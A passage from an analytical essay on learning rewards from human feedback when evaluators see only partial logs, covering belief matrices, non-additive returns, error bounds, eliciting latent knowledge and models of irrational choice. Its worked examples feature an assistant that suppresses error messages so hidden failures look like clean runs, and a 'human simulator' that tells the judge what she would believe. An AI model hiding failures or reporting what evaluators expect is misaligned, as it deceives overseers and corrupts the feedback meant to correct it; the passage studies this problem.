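The evaluator's internal state may also change as she reads. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, give the example of someone who becomes frustrated or amused while reading a language model's answer. They write her satisfaction at each step as r(s, u, a), where s is the text so far, a is the next token and u is her internal state. The learner never observes u, which can depend on everything that came before. Averaging over her possible internal states, given the text so far, gives a reward that depends on history. Lang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the evaluator has no such states.

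It isn't obvious that all of these should count as values. Bowling and colleagues answer the evidence on human irrationality by separating people's goals from how they act on them. The peak–end judge may have additive goals and a bad memory, in which case the mistake lies in the model of how she chooses, not in her return function. A learner that has only her answers can't easily tell a bad memory from goals that aren't additive.

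### What a wrong sum costs

The NumPy example shows how much damage a small departure from additivity can do. The calculation here extends the example and is not in Lang and colleagues' paper. A log that shows only Python can come from either a stop, worth 1, or a quiet NumPy installation, worth 6. The evaluator gives the quiet installation probability p_D.

The learner works out the value of stopping after Python from three other logs, each with only one explanation. Stopping at once is worth 0. A failed NumPy attempt is worth −1 without Python and 0 with it, so Python is worth 1, and if returns are sums, stopping after Python is worth 0 + 1 = 1. The learner multiplies this value by 1 − p_D, subtracts the product from the value of the ambiguous log, and divides the result by p_D to get the value of the quiet installation.

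Now suppose she dislikes a job stopped halfway by 2 more than the sum implies, so that stopping after Python is really worth −1 to her. The log is then worth 6p_D − (1 − p_D). The learner still puts stopping at 1, and infers for the quiet installation

(6p_D − (1 − p_D) − (1 − p_D)) / p_D = 6 − 2(1 − p_D)/p_D

| Her belief in a quiet installation, p_D | Inferred return (true value 6) | Error |
|---|---|---|
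| 0.9 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | −12 | 18 |

At p_D = 0.1, an error of 2 becomes an error of 18. She thinks the quiet installation is unlikely, so it has little effect on her judgment of the log, but the learner attributes the entire discrepancy to it.

Whether this hurts depends on the alternatives. Suppose the installation works half the time. If verbose logging carries a 1-point penalty, the learner installs verbosely and loses half a point, just as the naive learner did at p_D = 0.1. If the penalty is 4.5 points, the verbose installation averages only 0.75, and the learner stops after Python, which it values at 1 but she values at −1. A naive learner that can assign any return to any trajectory would value the ambiguous log at −0.3 and choose the verbose installation, so in this case correcting for her beliefs leaves her worse off than ignoring them.

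More data doesn't expose the mistake. The example has five different logs and additive returns have five free parameters, so the learner can fit any pattern of answers perfectly. Her violation of the fifth axiom would show up if someone described the runs to her in full and offered her the axiom's two coin tosses. The first gives either Python and then stopping, or a failed NumPy attempt without Python. The second gives either Python and then a failed attempt, or stopping at once. If her returns were sums, she would value both tosses at 0, but she values the first at −1.

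### Putting the past into the state

The standard reply is that the states were too coarse. If a state includes everything that has happened so far, one can define the reward for step t after history h as

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The intermediate terms then cancel, so the rewards along a trajectory add up to its total value. This construction, from Bowling and colleagues, makes every return function additive over a rich enough set of states.

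In the NumPy example it is enough to give "stopped with half the job done" its own state, with its own reward. This removes the false premise, but it also leaves six unknown returns and only five logs. At p_D = 0.1 the ambiguous log is worth −0.3, and the feedback fits any pair of returns that average to this:

| Quiet installation | Stopping after Python | Value of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.3 |
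| −12 | 1 | 0.1 × (−12) + 0.9 × 1 = −0.3 |
| 24 | −3 | 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × (−3) = −0.3 |

All three are feedback-compatible, so an evaluator with any of these values would have given the same answers. An assistant trained on the last row would try the quiet installation, while one trained on the middle row would avoid it. This ambiguity still seems better than confidently inferring −12, because a designer who calculates it can see that the question is unresolved.

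Putting the whole history into the state also makes learning inefficient. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock in which each digit clicks only if all the digits so far are right. With six digits and ten positions each, there are a million full sequences to tell apart. In general, with S states, A actions and H steps, treating the history as the state gives the learning bounds a term that grows like SA raised to a power proportional to H. Their algorithms model the internal state directly and replace that term with a polynomial one, though their bounds also depend on how complex the reward model is.

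One can also keep a small summary of the past. *RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton, a simple machine that tracks which subtasks the agent has finished and in what order. It proves that learning from comparisons gets close to the best policy for a history-dependent goal of this kind if the comparisons are consistent, the learned reward is flexible enough and the agent explores enough. But the automaton also provides the comparisons, so somebody already knew which parts of the past matter. With a human evaluator, we would have to find that out. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) has people rate whole episodes instead, and allows the best policy to depend on history.

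Some methods still add up rewards over steps. For example, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people for the reasons behind their choices, but scores a clip by aggregating the predicted rewards for its steps. Lang and Forré's more general theory instead sums over features of the trajectory, which can describe the trajectory as a whole.

### Judging a clip by what comes next

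A person whose values do add up may still not judge a short clip by the rewards inside it. A chess player shown ten moves will look at the final position, even if winning is all she cares about. To write this down, let V*(s) be the expected return from state s onwards under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) the same quantity if the agent first takes action a. For a clip that ends in state s_T, the rival scores, leaving out discounting, are:

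| Model | Score of the clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) |
| Negative regret | Σₜ [Q*(sₜ, aₜ) − V*(sₜ)] |
| Bootstrapped return | Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) |

In each case the difference between two scores goes into the usual sigmoid.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed modelling human preferences using regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. A clip of two steps towards the destination has the same partial return, −2, as a clip of two steps away from it. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the vehicle wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

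The test used 1,812 choices by 50 people who had first learned the rules and payoffs of a delivery game on a grid. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving the option people actually chose a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively, so neither model predicted individual choices well. Both models produced near-optimal policies when given plenty of data, and the regret model did so more often when data was scarce.

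Partial return also has a theoretical weakness. Adding 2 to the reward of every step does not change comparisons based on partial return between clips of equal length, although it would change comparisons based on regret. But a reward of −1 per step becomes +1, so the best policy is now to avoid the destination forever.

Judging by regret ignores luck, however. In the CUDA example, if the installation works half the time, trying it with normal logging is the best action whether or not it succeeds. An evaluator who sees everything and judges by regret would therefore be indifferent between success and a visible failure, and a learner that assumes the evaluator adds up rewards would conclude that the two are worth the same. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how they are asked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback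 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids choosing between regret and summed reward by comparing full trajectories that begin and end in the same state, where the two models agree if the environment involves no chance, but this makes it harder to tell which step deserves the credit.

Regret also assumes that the evaluator knows the best continuation. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The evaluator wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. A learner that knows the real grid and assumes she judges by regret will infer that she values the left edge for its own sake.

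Their bootstrapped return adds V(s_T), her estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. Clips of different lengths can separate this estimate from her rewards. If being at the left edge is worth 8 to her and a one-step clip ending there is worth 7, the step has a reward of −1, and the 8 is her estimate of what will follow. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V together reproduce all her preferences between clips, then r is a correct reward function. The proof assumes that her long-run goals are additive and that she judges every clip by imagining the same kind of continuation, in which the starting point has no lasting effect. In their simulations, the method recovered the reward function efficiently even when the simulated human had false beliefs about the environment.

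People's expectations about the AI also seem to matter. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed one group a video of a self-driving car behaving well and another group a video of it crashing. Both groups then compared clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. The group that had seen the crash favoured caution more (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

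These beliefs are about the future. Marklund and Van Roy's evaluator has seen the whole clip and guesses what comes next, whereas Lang and colleagues' evaluator judges complete runs and guesses what happened. Someone who reads the log of a half-finished job has to do both. Combining the two models, she would value the log o at

Σₛ B(s | o) [Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)]

A belief-aware learner could still use this formula because it is linear in the unknown rewards and expectations. But each possible last state adds its own unknown V, and when a log fits two clips with different endings, the learner can recover only a mixture of their V values from it.

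## When the assumed beliefs are wrong

A belief-aware learner treats the evaluator's belief matrix as known. This is true in the simulated examples because the researchers wrote the matrix themselves. With a real evaluator, someone has to estimate the matrix and will get it at least slightly wrong. How much the error matters depends on the case. In the NumPy example, misjudging one probability by 0.03 can undo the whole correction or make no difference.

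### Where a belief matrix could come from

One option is to derive the matrix from Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues describe an evaluator who knows how the environment works and which states produce which log entries, but doesn't know which policy she is watching. She starts with a prior, a probability for each policy π that the AI might have. With each new log entry o′, she updates her belief about the policy and the states so far:

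new belief ∝ P(o′ | s′) × [Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)] × old belief

Here s is the latest state, s′ is a possible next state, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The first factor is the chance that s′ produces the new entry, and the second is the chance that the policy gets from s to s′. The sign ∝ means that she then rescales the results to add up to 1. Summing over policies at the end gives her probability for each trajectory, and these probabilities form a row of the belief matrix.

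Suppose the assistant has installed the drivers, CUDA installs correctly half the time, and the next log entry is blank. The evaluator has three policies in mind:

| Policy after the drivers | Prior | Chance of a blank entry | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Try CUDA, normal logging | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA, errors suppressed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

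Her suspicion, the probability she gives to a hidden failure, is therefore 0.5. She started out thinking that suppressing errors was twice as likely as stopping, but an assistant that suppresses errors leaves a clean log only half the time. When r is 1, naive training stops rewarding hidden failures once her suspicion reaches 5/6. To reach that level, she would have to start out thinking that suppressing errors was ten times as likely as stopping.

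This derivation replaces many unknown numbers with fewer, but the learner still needs her prior over policies. It must also assume that she applies Bayes' rule and has correct beliefs about the environment. If she wrongly thinks that CUDA installs correctly 90% of the time, the same prior gives a suspicion of only 0.17.

Her beliefs also change as she reads. Suppose she reads three clean logs in a row, believes they come from the same assistant, and uses her conclusions from each log as the prior for the next. Her suspicion goes from 0.5 to 0.33 to 0.2, because an assistant that kept trying to install CUDA should have succeeded by now. No single row of a fixed matrix can represent all three values. Meanwhile, training may be pushing the assistant towards suppressing errors, in which case her suspicion should be rising instead of falling.

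Alternatively, after she has read a clean log, an interviewer could ask how likely she thinks it is that the assistant hid an error. This assumes that she can put a number on it, that the number matches the belief she used when comparing logs, and that the question doesn't change her mind. Asking people about hidden errors seems likely to make them suspicious. The NumPy example needs only one such number, because only one log fits more than one trajectory. But when logs have thousands of lines, nobody could answer the question for every possible log.

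Lang and colleagues also suggest learning a model of the evaluator's beliefs. One could show people the logs of recorded runs, ask what they think happened, and train a model to predict their answers. That model would have to remain accurate for the logs that later policies produce, and training tends to produce logs unlike any that people have seen before. The comparisons used to learn the evaluator's values can't also be used to learn her beliefs without further assumptions about how she chooses. Since beliefs differ between people, the learner needs either a matrix for each evaluator or a single matrix for an average evaluator, which may not match anyone's beliefs.

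### One wrong number in the NumPy example

As before, an evaluator who assigns probability p_D to a quiet NumPy installation values the log that shows only Python at 1 + 5p_D. The following calculation extends the example and is not a result from the paper.

Suppose the learner assumes that her probability is q. Having worked out that stopping is worth 1, it infers that the quiet installation is worth

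(1 + 5p_D − (1 − q)) / q = 1 + 5p_D/q

This is 6, the true value, if q equals p_D. Otherwise it can be a long way off:

| Assumed belief q | Inferred return if p_D is 0.1 | Inferred return if p_D is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 46 |
| 0.13 | 4.8 | 35.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Suppose the penalty r for verbose output is 1 and NumPy installs correctly half the time. A successful verbose installation is then worth 5. Verbose and quiet installations are equally likely to work, so the learner correctly chooses the quiet one if it infers a return above 5 for a successful quiet installation. If p_D is 0.1, any q above 0.125 makes the learner choose the verbose policy, as a naive learner would. If p_D is 0.9, no error in q can make it choose the verbose policy, because even an assumed belief of 1 gives an inferred return of 5.5.

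Assuming too low a belief causes the opposite mistake. Suppose p_D is 0.1, the learner assumes 0.05, and NumPy installs correctly only one time in ten. The assistant should stop after installing Python, because stopping is worth 1 and a quiet attempt at NumPy is worth 0.6 on average. But the learner values a quiet success at 11, and therefore an attempt at 1.1, so it makes the attempt. In this case a naive learner does better than one with a bad estimate of her beliefs. It stops, because stopping has an apparent return of 1.5 and a quiet attempt has one of only 0.15.

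The table also shows the error that comes from using one matrix for two people. Both evaluators value the quiet installation at 6, but one has a belief of 0.1 and the other has a belief of 0.9. A learner that assumes a belief of 0.5 for everyone infers a return of 2 from the first and 10 from the second. It wrongly attributes the difference in their feedback to their values rather than to their beliefs about what happened.

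### A bound on the error

Lang and colleagues prove a robustness result, their Theorem 5.4, for cases where the *ambiguity* is zero. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the return function that no amount of the given feedback could reveal. Let B be the evaluator's true belief matrix and B + Δ the matrix that the learner assumes. The learner picks the additive return function G̃ for which (B + Δ)·G̃ comes closest to B·G, the values she actually gives to the logs. If the size of Δ is at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

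‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

with Q = XY(12XY² + 1). The length ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared returns, and the size of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a list of numbers. The error in the inferred return is therefore at most proportional to the error in the beliefs, and Q depends only on the true belief matrix.

Y is the largest factor by which B stretches any additive return function. In the paper's notation, X is ‖(r(B)ᵀr(B))⁻¹‖, where r(B) is B applied only to additive return functions. X equals 1/m², where m is the smallest factor by which B stretches any of them.

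The number m measures how little a change in her values can affect her feedback. If m is zero, some change in the returns leaves the value of every log the same, so the ambiguity is not zero and the theorem doesn't apply. If m is small but positive, some change in the returns has only a small effect on her feedback. To recover that change, the learner has to magnify the effect, which also magnifies any error in the assumed beliefs.

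In the NumPy example, the faintest trace comes mainly from changing the value of the quiet installation. When p_D is 0.1, raising that value by 1 raises the value of the log by only 0.1. X is about 346 when p_D is 0.1 and about 4 when p_D is 0.9, while Y is 1 in both cases. This fits the table, where the same small mistake near the true belief does much more harm when p_D is 0.1.

The bound is far too loose to use here. At p_D = 0.1, the theorem's condition on ρ allows an error in q of only about 0.0005. Such an error changes the inferred return by 0.025 points, while the bound allows a change of about 8,000. The paper also gives a tighter bound for square, invertible matrices. The same argument works here because the example has as many logs as free parameters, and it reduces the 8,000 to about 4. The theorem is still useful because it guarantees that the inferred return doesn't jump when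 the assumed beliefs are very nearly right. It also limits the harm to the policy, because a learner whose estimate of every policy's expected return is off by at most ε picks a policy at most 2ε worse than the best one.

The theorem doesn't cover an error as large as assuming a belief of 0.13 instead of 0.1, which is enough to bring back the verbose policy. It also doesn't cover the CUDA example, where the ambiguity isn't zero. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not errors are suppressed, so even a learner with the correct matrix can infer only an average of the two returns from her choices.

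The theorem also assumes that the learner knows exactly how much she values each log. A real learner estimates these values from a limited number of choices, and the inversion magnifies the estimation errors too. At p_D = 0.1, a learner that overestimates the value of the Python log by 0.1 overestimates the value of the quiet installation by 1 point.

### When the learner doesn't know what she saw

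So far the learner has had the same log as the evaluator. If she watches a robot across a room instead, the learner may have a full record of what the robot did but no record of what she noticed. Lang and colleagues treat this case by assuming that the learner knows the probability of each observation given each trajectory. The choice frequencies it sees are then averages over everything she might have observed:

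P(s ≻ s′) = average of P(o ≻ o′) over the possible observations o of s and o′ of s′

The learner has to undo two steps, first this averaging and then the evaluator's beliefs. In the paper's example, outcome a is worth −1 and outcome b is worth 2. The evaluator perceives the outcome correctly two times in three and thinks beforehand that both are equally likely. When she thinks she saw a, she values it at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0, and when she thinks she saw b, she values it at 1. With β at 1, she prefers what she perceives as b to what she perceives as a 73.1% of the time. But she sometimes misperceives one or both outcomes, so when the true outcomes are b and a, she chooses b only 57.7% of the time.

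A naive learner would infer from 57.7% that b is 0.31 points better than a. A learner that knows how often she misperceives can recover the 73.1%, which implies a gap of 1 between the two observations. Correcting for her beliefs then triples the gap to its true value of 3. The learner needs accurate frequencies. If it measured 58.7% instead of 57.7%, it would infer a gap of about 3.5.

Lang and colleagues prove that this works in general if the averaging is reversible and the ambiguity is zero. Averaging is always reversible when each trajectory produces exactly one observation, since the learner can then work out what she saw. With random observations, it isn't enough that every outcome has its own pattern. In one of their counterexamples, three outcomes produce three observations with these probabilities:

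| Outcome | First observation | Second observation | Third observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| c | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Someone who could observe the same outcome repeatedly would eventually know which one it was. But the probabilities for c are exactly halfway between those for a and b. If she thinks all three are equally likely beforehand, raising the values of a and b by 1 each and lowering the value of c by 2 changes none of her choices.

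### Buying some full observations

The designer could avoid estimating beliefs by paying evaluators to investigate some runs in full. In the NumPy example, comparisons between fully visible runs would show that the quiet installation is worth 6, whatever the evaluator believes when she reads a log. The designer could also use these comparisons to check the belief matrix. If the evaluator values the quiet installation at 6, stopping at 1, and the ambiguous log at 1.5, then p_D must be (1.5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.1, provided she judges runs by the same values whether she sees the full run or only the log.

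Full investigations are expensive, so the designer has to decide how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a similar choice for language models that answer questions with two possible answers. They generated cheap, unreliable labels with a small language model and took the correct answers as expensive labels. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the cheap labels first and the expensive ones second. With expensive labels at 1 unit and cheap ones at a tenth of that, the best mixtures on average over three data sets were:

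| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On a small budget, many rough labels help more than a few correct ones. Once the model has learned what it can from rough labels, the money is better spent on correct ones, because more rough labels add little. Adding two example questions and their answers to each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at the same cost. Larger models seemed to need fewer labels, though several other factors could explain the result for the largest model, GPT-4o-mini.

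It isn't clear how well these proportions carry over to evaluators who read logs. The cheap labels came from a small model, whose mistakes may be more varied than those of people who all read the same clean log and miss the same hidden failure. More labels from such people would only make the learner more confident in the mistake. Mallen and Belrose also doubt how closely their tasks resemble those that challenge human experts, and they didn't test methods for reaching more than 99% accuracy. Full investigation may also be infeasible where it matters most, as in their example of a subtle security flaw in complex software, which would be extremely expensive to label reliably.

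### Asking the AI what happened

The assistant that ran the commands may have information the evaluator lacks. If she could ask it whether an installation failed and get a reliable answer, she could judge the run almost as if she had seen it. Getting such answers is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center.

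Training the AI to answer is the difficult part. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the AI's internal representations contain, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the evidence available to her. If the log contains an error message, both report a failure. If the assistant has suppressed the message, the direct translator still reports the failure, but the human simulator might report that the assistant stopped after installing the drivers. Training that rewards answers the judge finds convincing can't be relied on to produce a direct translator, and may instead produce a human simulator, which has in effect learned the judge's belief matrix but uses it to repeat her mistakes.

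Lang and colleagues point out that this approach removes the need to model the human's beliefs but requires understanding the AI's. This means translating the AI's concepts into human ones, which they described as an unsolved problem in 2024. *MechELK* (2026) proposes a framework based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network.

In a simpler approach, Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator, including her weaknesses, to each training prompt, and then describe a better evaluator when they use the model. They hope the model learns how its answers should depend on the evaluator, and can extend this to an evaluator stricter than any described in training.

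In one of their experiments, a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. The prompt stated how suggestible she was. At test time it described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, a setting that never occurred in training. The results, averaged over nine training runs per method, were:

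| Training | False-positive rate (accepting wrong answers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average for correct descriptions combines two different results. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to follow the description, while in the other three it kept the original model's tendency to agree with the user.

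In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted texts labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so labelling offset only part of the drop caused by the slanted texts.

Both tasks are easy compared with working out what happened behind a log, since a model of this size can presumably add two digits. The method also still needs a description of the evaluator. Random descriptions gave no improvement, so someone has to understand her mistakes well enough to describe them.

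## Assumptions about how rationally people choose

The belief matrix describes what the evaluator thinks happened when she reads a log. Even with a perfect matrix, the learner must also assume how she chooses based on that belief and her values, and so far that assumption has been the logistic formula. A mistake in the matrix or in this assumption causes errors in the inferred rewards, and the learner often can't tell from her choices which of the two is wrong.

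### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover many kinds of feedback. It needs the set of options the person could have chosen from, and a *grounding function* ψ, which translates each option into something the robot might do. The probability that she chooses option c is then

P(c) = exp(β G(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β G(ψ(c′)))

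where the sum runs over all her options c′. If an option could stand for several trajectories, G(ψ(c)) is their average return. With two options, this is the sigmoid from before. What changes between kinds of feedback is the options and their translation:

| Feedback | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The chosen trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have performed | The one she performed |
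| Correction | Every push she could give the robot's arm | The planned motion, smoothly bent to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | The robot stays put or carries on |
| Instruction | Everything she might have said | Any trajectory that fits her words |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

Suppose the evaluator in the CUDA example takes over the keyboard after the drivers are in place. If the installation works half the time, her three options have average returns of 3.5 (normal logging), 3 (errors suppressed) and 1 (stopping). With β = 1, the formula predicts she will pick them 59%, 36% and 5% of the time.

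Nobody shows her a list of these options, so the learner has to guess which ones she considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward. For example, if she has never heard of the command that suppresses errors, her not using it is no evidence that she dislikes hidden errors.

Lang and colleagues point out that their evaluator is another instance of this scheme. She chooses between two logs, and the grounding function maps each log to the trajectories she thinks may have produced it, as a row of the belief matrix does. In most of the other cases the designer can write the grounding function down, but here it consists of the evaluator's own beliefs.

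One argument for the formula is that it assumes little. Jeon and colleagues derive it by fixing how far a person falls short of the best option on average and assuming nothing else about how she chooses. That is reasonable if we know nothing about her mistakes, but psychologists know quite a lot about people's mistakes, many of which go in a consistent direction.

### Where the formula goes wrong

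*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long things take. A learner that allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and misjudged how long the work would take, or wanted to finish even later. A learner that wrongly assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasures can do worse. It may conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can write it again.

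The evaluator's attitude to risk can also mislead the learner. The following calculations extend the CUDA example and are not in any of the papers. With suspicion at 0.5 and r at 1, the clean log is worth −2 on average, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A cautious evaluator might treat the log as worth −3 because the possible failure bothers her. A learner that has her beliefs right but assumes she takes plain averages will mistake her caution for a stronger dislike of hidden failures, and infer that one is worth −7, because −3 is halfway between 1 and −7.

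The formula also uses the same β for every question, but some questions are harder than others. Getting β wrong by the same factor everywhere is harmless when the evaluator sees everything, but here the error varies between questions. Suppose an evaluator who sees everything has β = 0.2, but successful installations produce such long records that β drops to 0.1 whenever one of them is in the pair. She now prefers success to stopping early in 73% of comparisons instead of 88%, so a learner that assumes β = 0.2 throughout infers a gap of 5 points instead of 10. It still correctly infers a gap of 5 between stopping and a visible failure.

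If the installation works 40% of the time, the assistant should try it, since an attempt with normal logging is worth 2 on average and stopping is worth 1. But the learner values a success at 6 and a failure at −4, so it values an attempt at 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0 and stops. Asking her to compare success with failure directly would expose an inconsistency, because her answers would imply a gap of 7.5 points, while the other two gaps add up to 10. But a learner that fits the best compromise between these gaps would still stop.

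Lang and colleagues concede that the formula does not hold in practice. They call it an optimistic assumption and expect real problems to be at least as bad as the ones they describe. That seems fair for their warnings about naive learners, because those learners go wrong even when the evaluator follows the formula. But the assumption is a weakness for the results on recovering the true return, which require her to follow it.

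### Inferring mistakes and preferences together

One alternative is to include people's mistakes in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a model of impatience in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so the same person would rather wait for the $110 when both payments are a month off, then change her mind when the month is over.

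A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* agent does and plans around it. Evans and colleagues describe each agent by its values, its beliefs about the world, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), how strongly it discounts, and how noisily it chooses. Given a sequence of actions, their program calculates how probable each combination of these is.

Their agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Her route makes no sense if she wanted doughnuts all along, because another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. If she knows about both branches, the program infers that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them as she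 passes. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated agent would.

If the program can't assume that Beth knows everything, her detour has another possible explanation. It leads past a noodle shop that is closed today, so perhaps she wanted noodles and falsely believed the shop was open. This explains her walk about as naturally as self-control and a preference for vegetables.

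Evans and colleagues compared the program with people in three experiments:

- 120 people, who knew that the agent had accurate knowledge and had already seen it go to the cafe twice, rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice, and to avoiding it for Beth.
- 31 people explained a route like Alice's in their own words, and 40 explained one like Beth's, without knowing what the agent knew. They and the program had the same three explanations at the top. False beliefs and plain preferences came ahead of temptation.
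- 50 people saw one agent choose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. 54% of them concluded that it preferred the cafe, and the program gave this a probability of 59%. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The third result is weaker than the 54% suggests, because the margin of error was 7 points and the range includes an even split. The experiments show that the program's inferences roughly match people's, but they can't show whether either are correct, because the agents are drawings with no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement. Still, their program considers false beliefs and preferences together and remains uncertain when the evidence fits both explanations.

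### The same choices from different beliefs

Beth's noodles have an exact counterpart in the NumPy example. The calculation is again an extension, not a result from the paper. Suppose the learner doesn't know the evaluator's belief p_D, the probability she gives to a quiet NumPy installation when the log shows only Python. It knows that stopping after Python is worth 1 and a successful verbose installation is worth 5, and it can tell from her choices that she values the ambiguous log at 1.5. If the installation works half the time, two explanations are:

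| | Belief 0.1, reward 5 for quiet NumPy | Belief 0.5, reward 1 for quiet NumPy |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ambiguous log | 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Average return of trying quietly | 3 | 1 |
| Average return of trying verbosely | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Return of stopping | 1 | 1 |

The assistant should install NumPy quietly if the first explanation is right, and verbosely if the second is. Comparing logs can't show which is right, because every other log could have been produced in only one way and so has the same value under both explanations. Her choices reveal only the product of belief and reward, 0.5, and any belief and reward with that product fit her choices equally well.

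This is why a learner can't simply fit the belief matrix along with the reward. It would find a good fit, but the belief and reward it inferred might both be wrong. The ambiguity discussed earlier adds a separate problem, since even a learner that knows the belief matrix can't detect some changes in the returns.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a learner can't find a person's reward function by choosing the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her false beliefs, biases and blunders. Her behaviour is the policy π = p(R), and the learner must infer both p and R from π.

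Without further assumptions about how a person chooses, her behaviour is compatible with every reward function. For any policy π and reward function R, there is a planner (a map from reward functions to policies) that produces π when given R, namely the one that produces π whatever the reward. Observing her for longer doesn't help, because this is true even if the learner has her full policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation.

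Some of the splits that fit are plainly absurd:

- She wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does. Each action she takes has a reward of 1 and every other action has 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates everything she does. Each action she takes has a reward of −1 and every other action has 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

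Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A program that produces any split that fits, including the true one, can also produce π by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines then turn π into any of the three absurd splits. The shortest programs for the absurd splits are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any split that fits, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to reject them.

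The true split is probably much longer. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Views of what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and even the same person's view changes with the order of the questions. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true split is longer, and they support this with informal arguments rather than a proof. Length also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true split is a single character.

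Their point about reversed preferences doesn't need the conjecture. Take the true reward function and planner, and reverse both, so that she wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it in the opposite way. This produces the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. For an evaluator who compares runs, the reversal takes one line:

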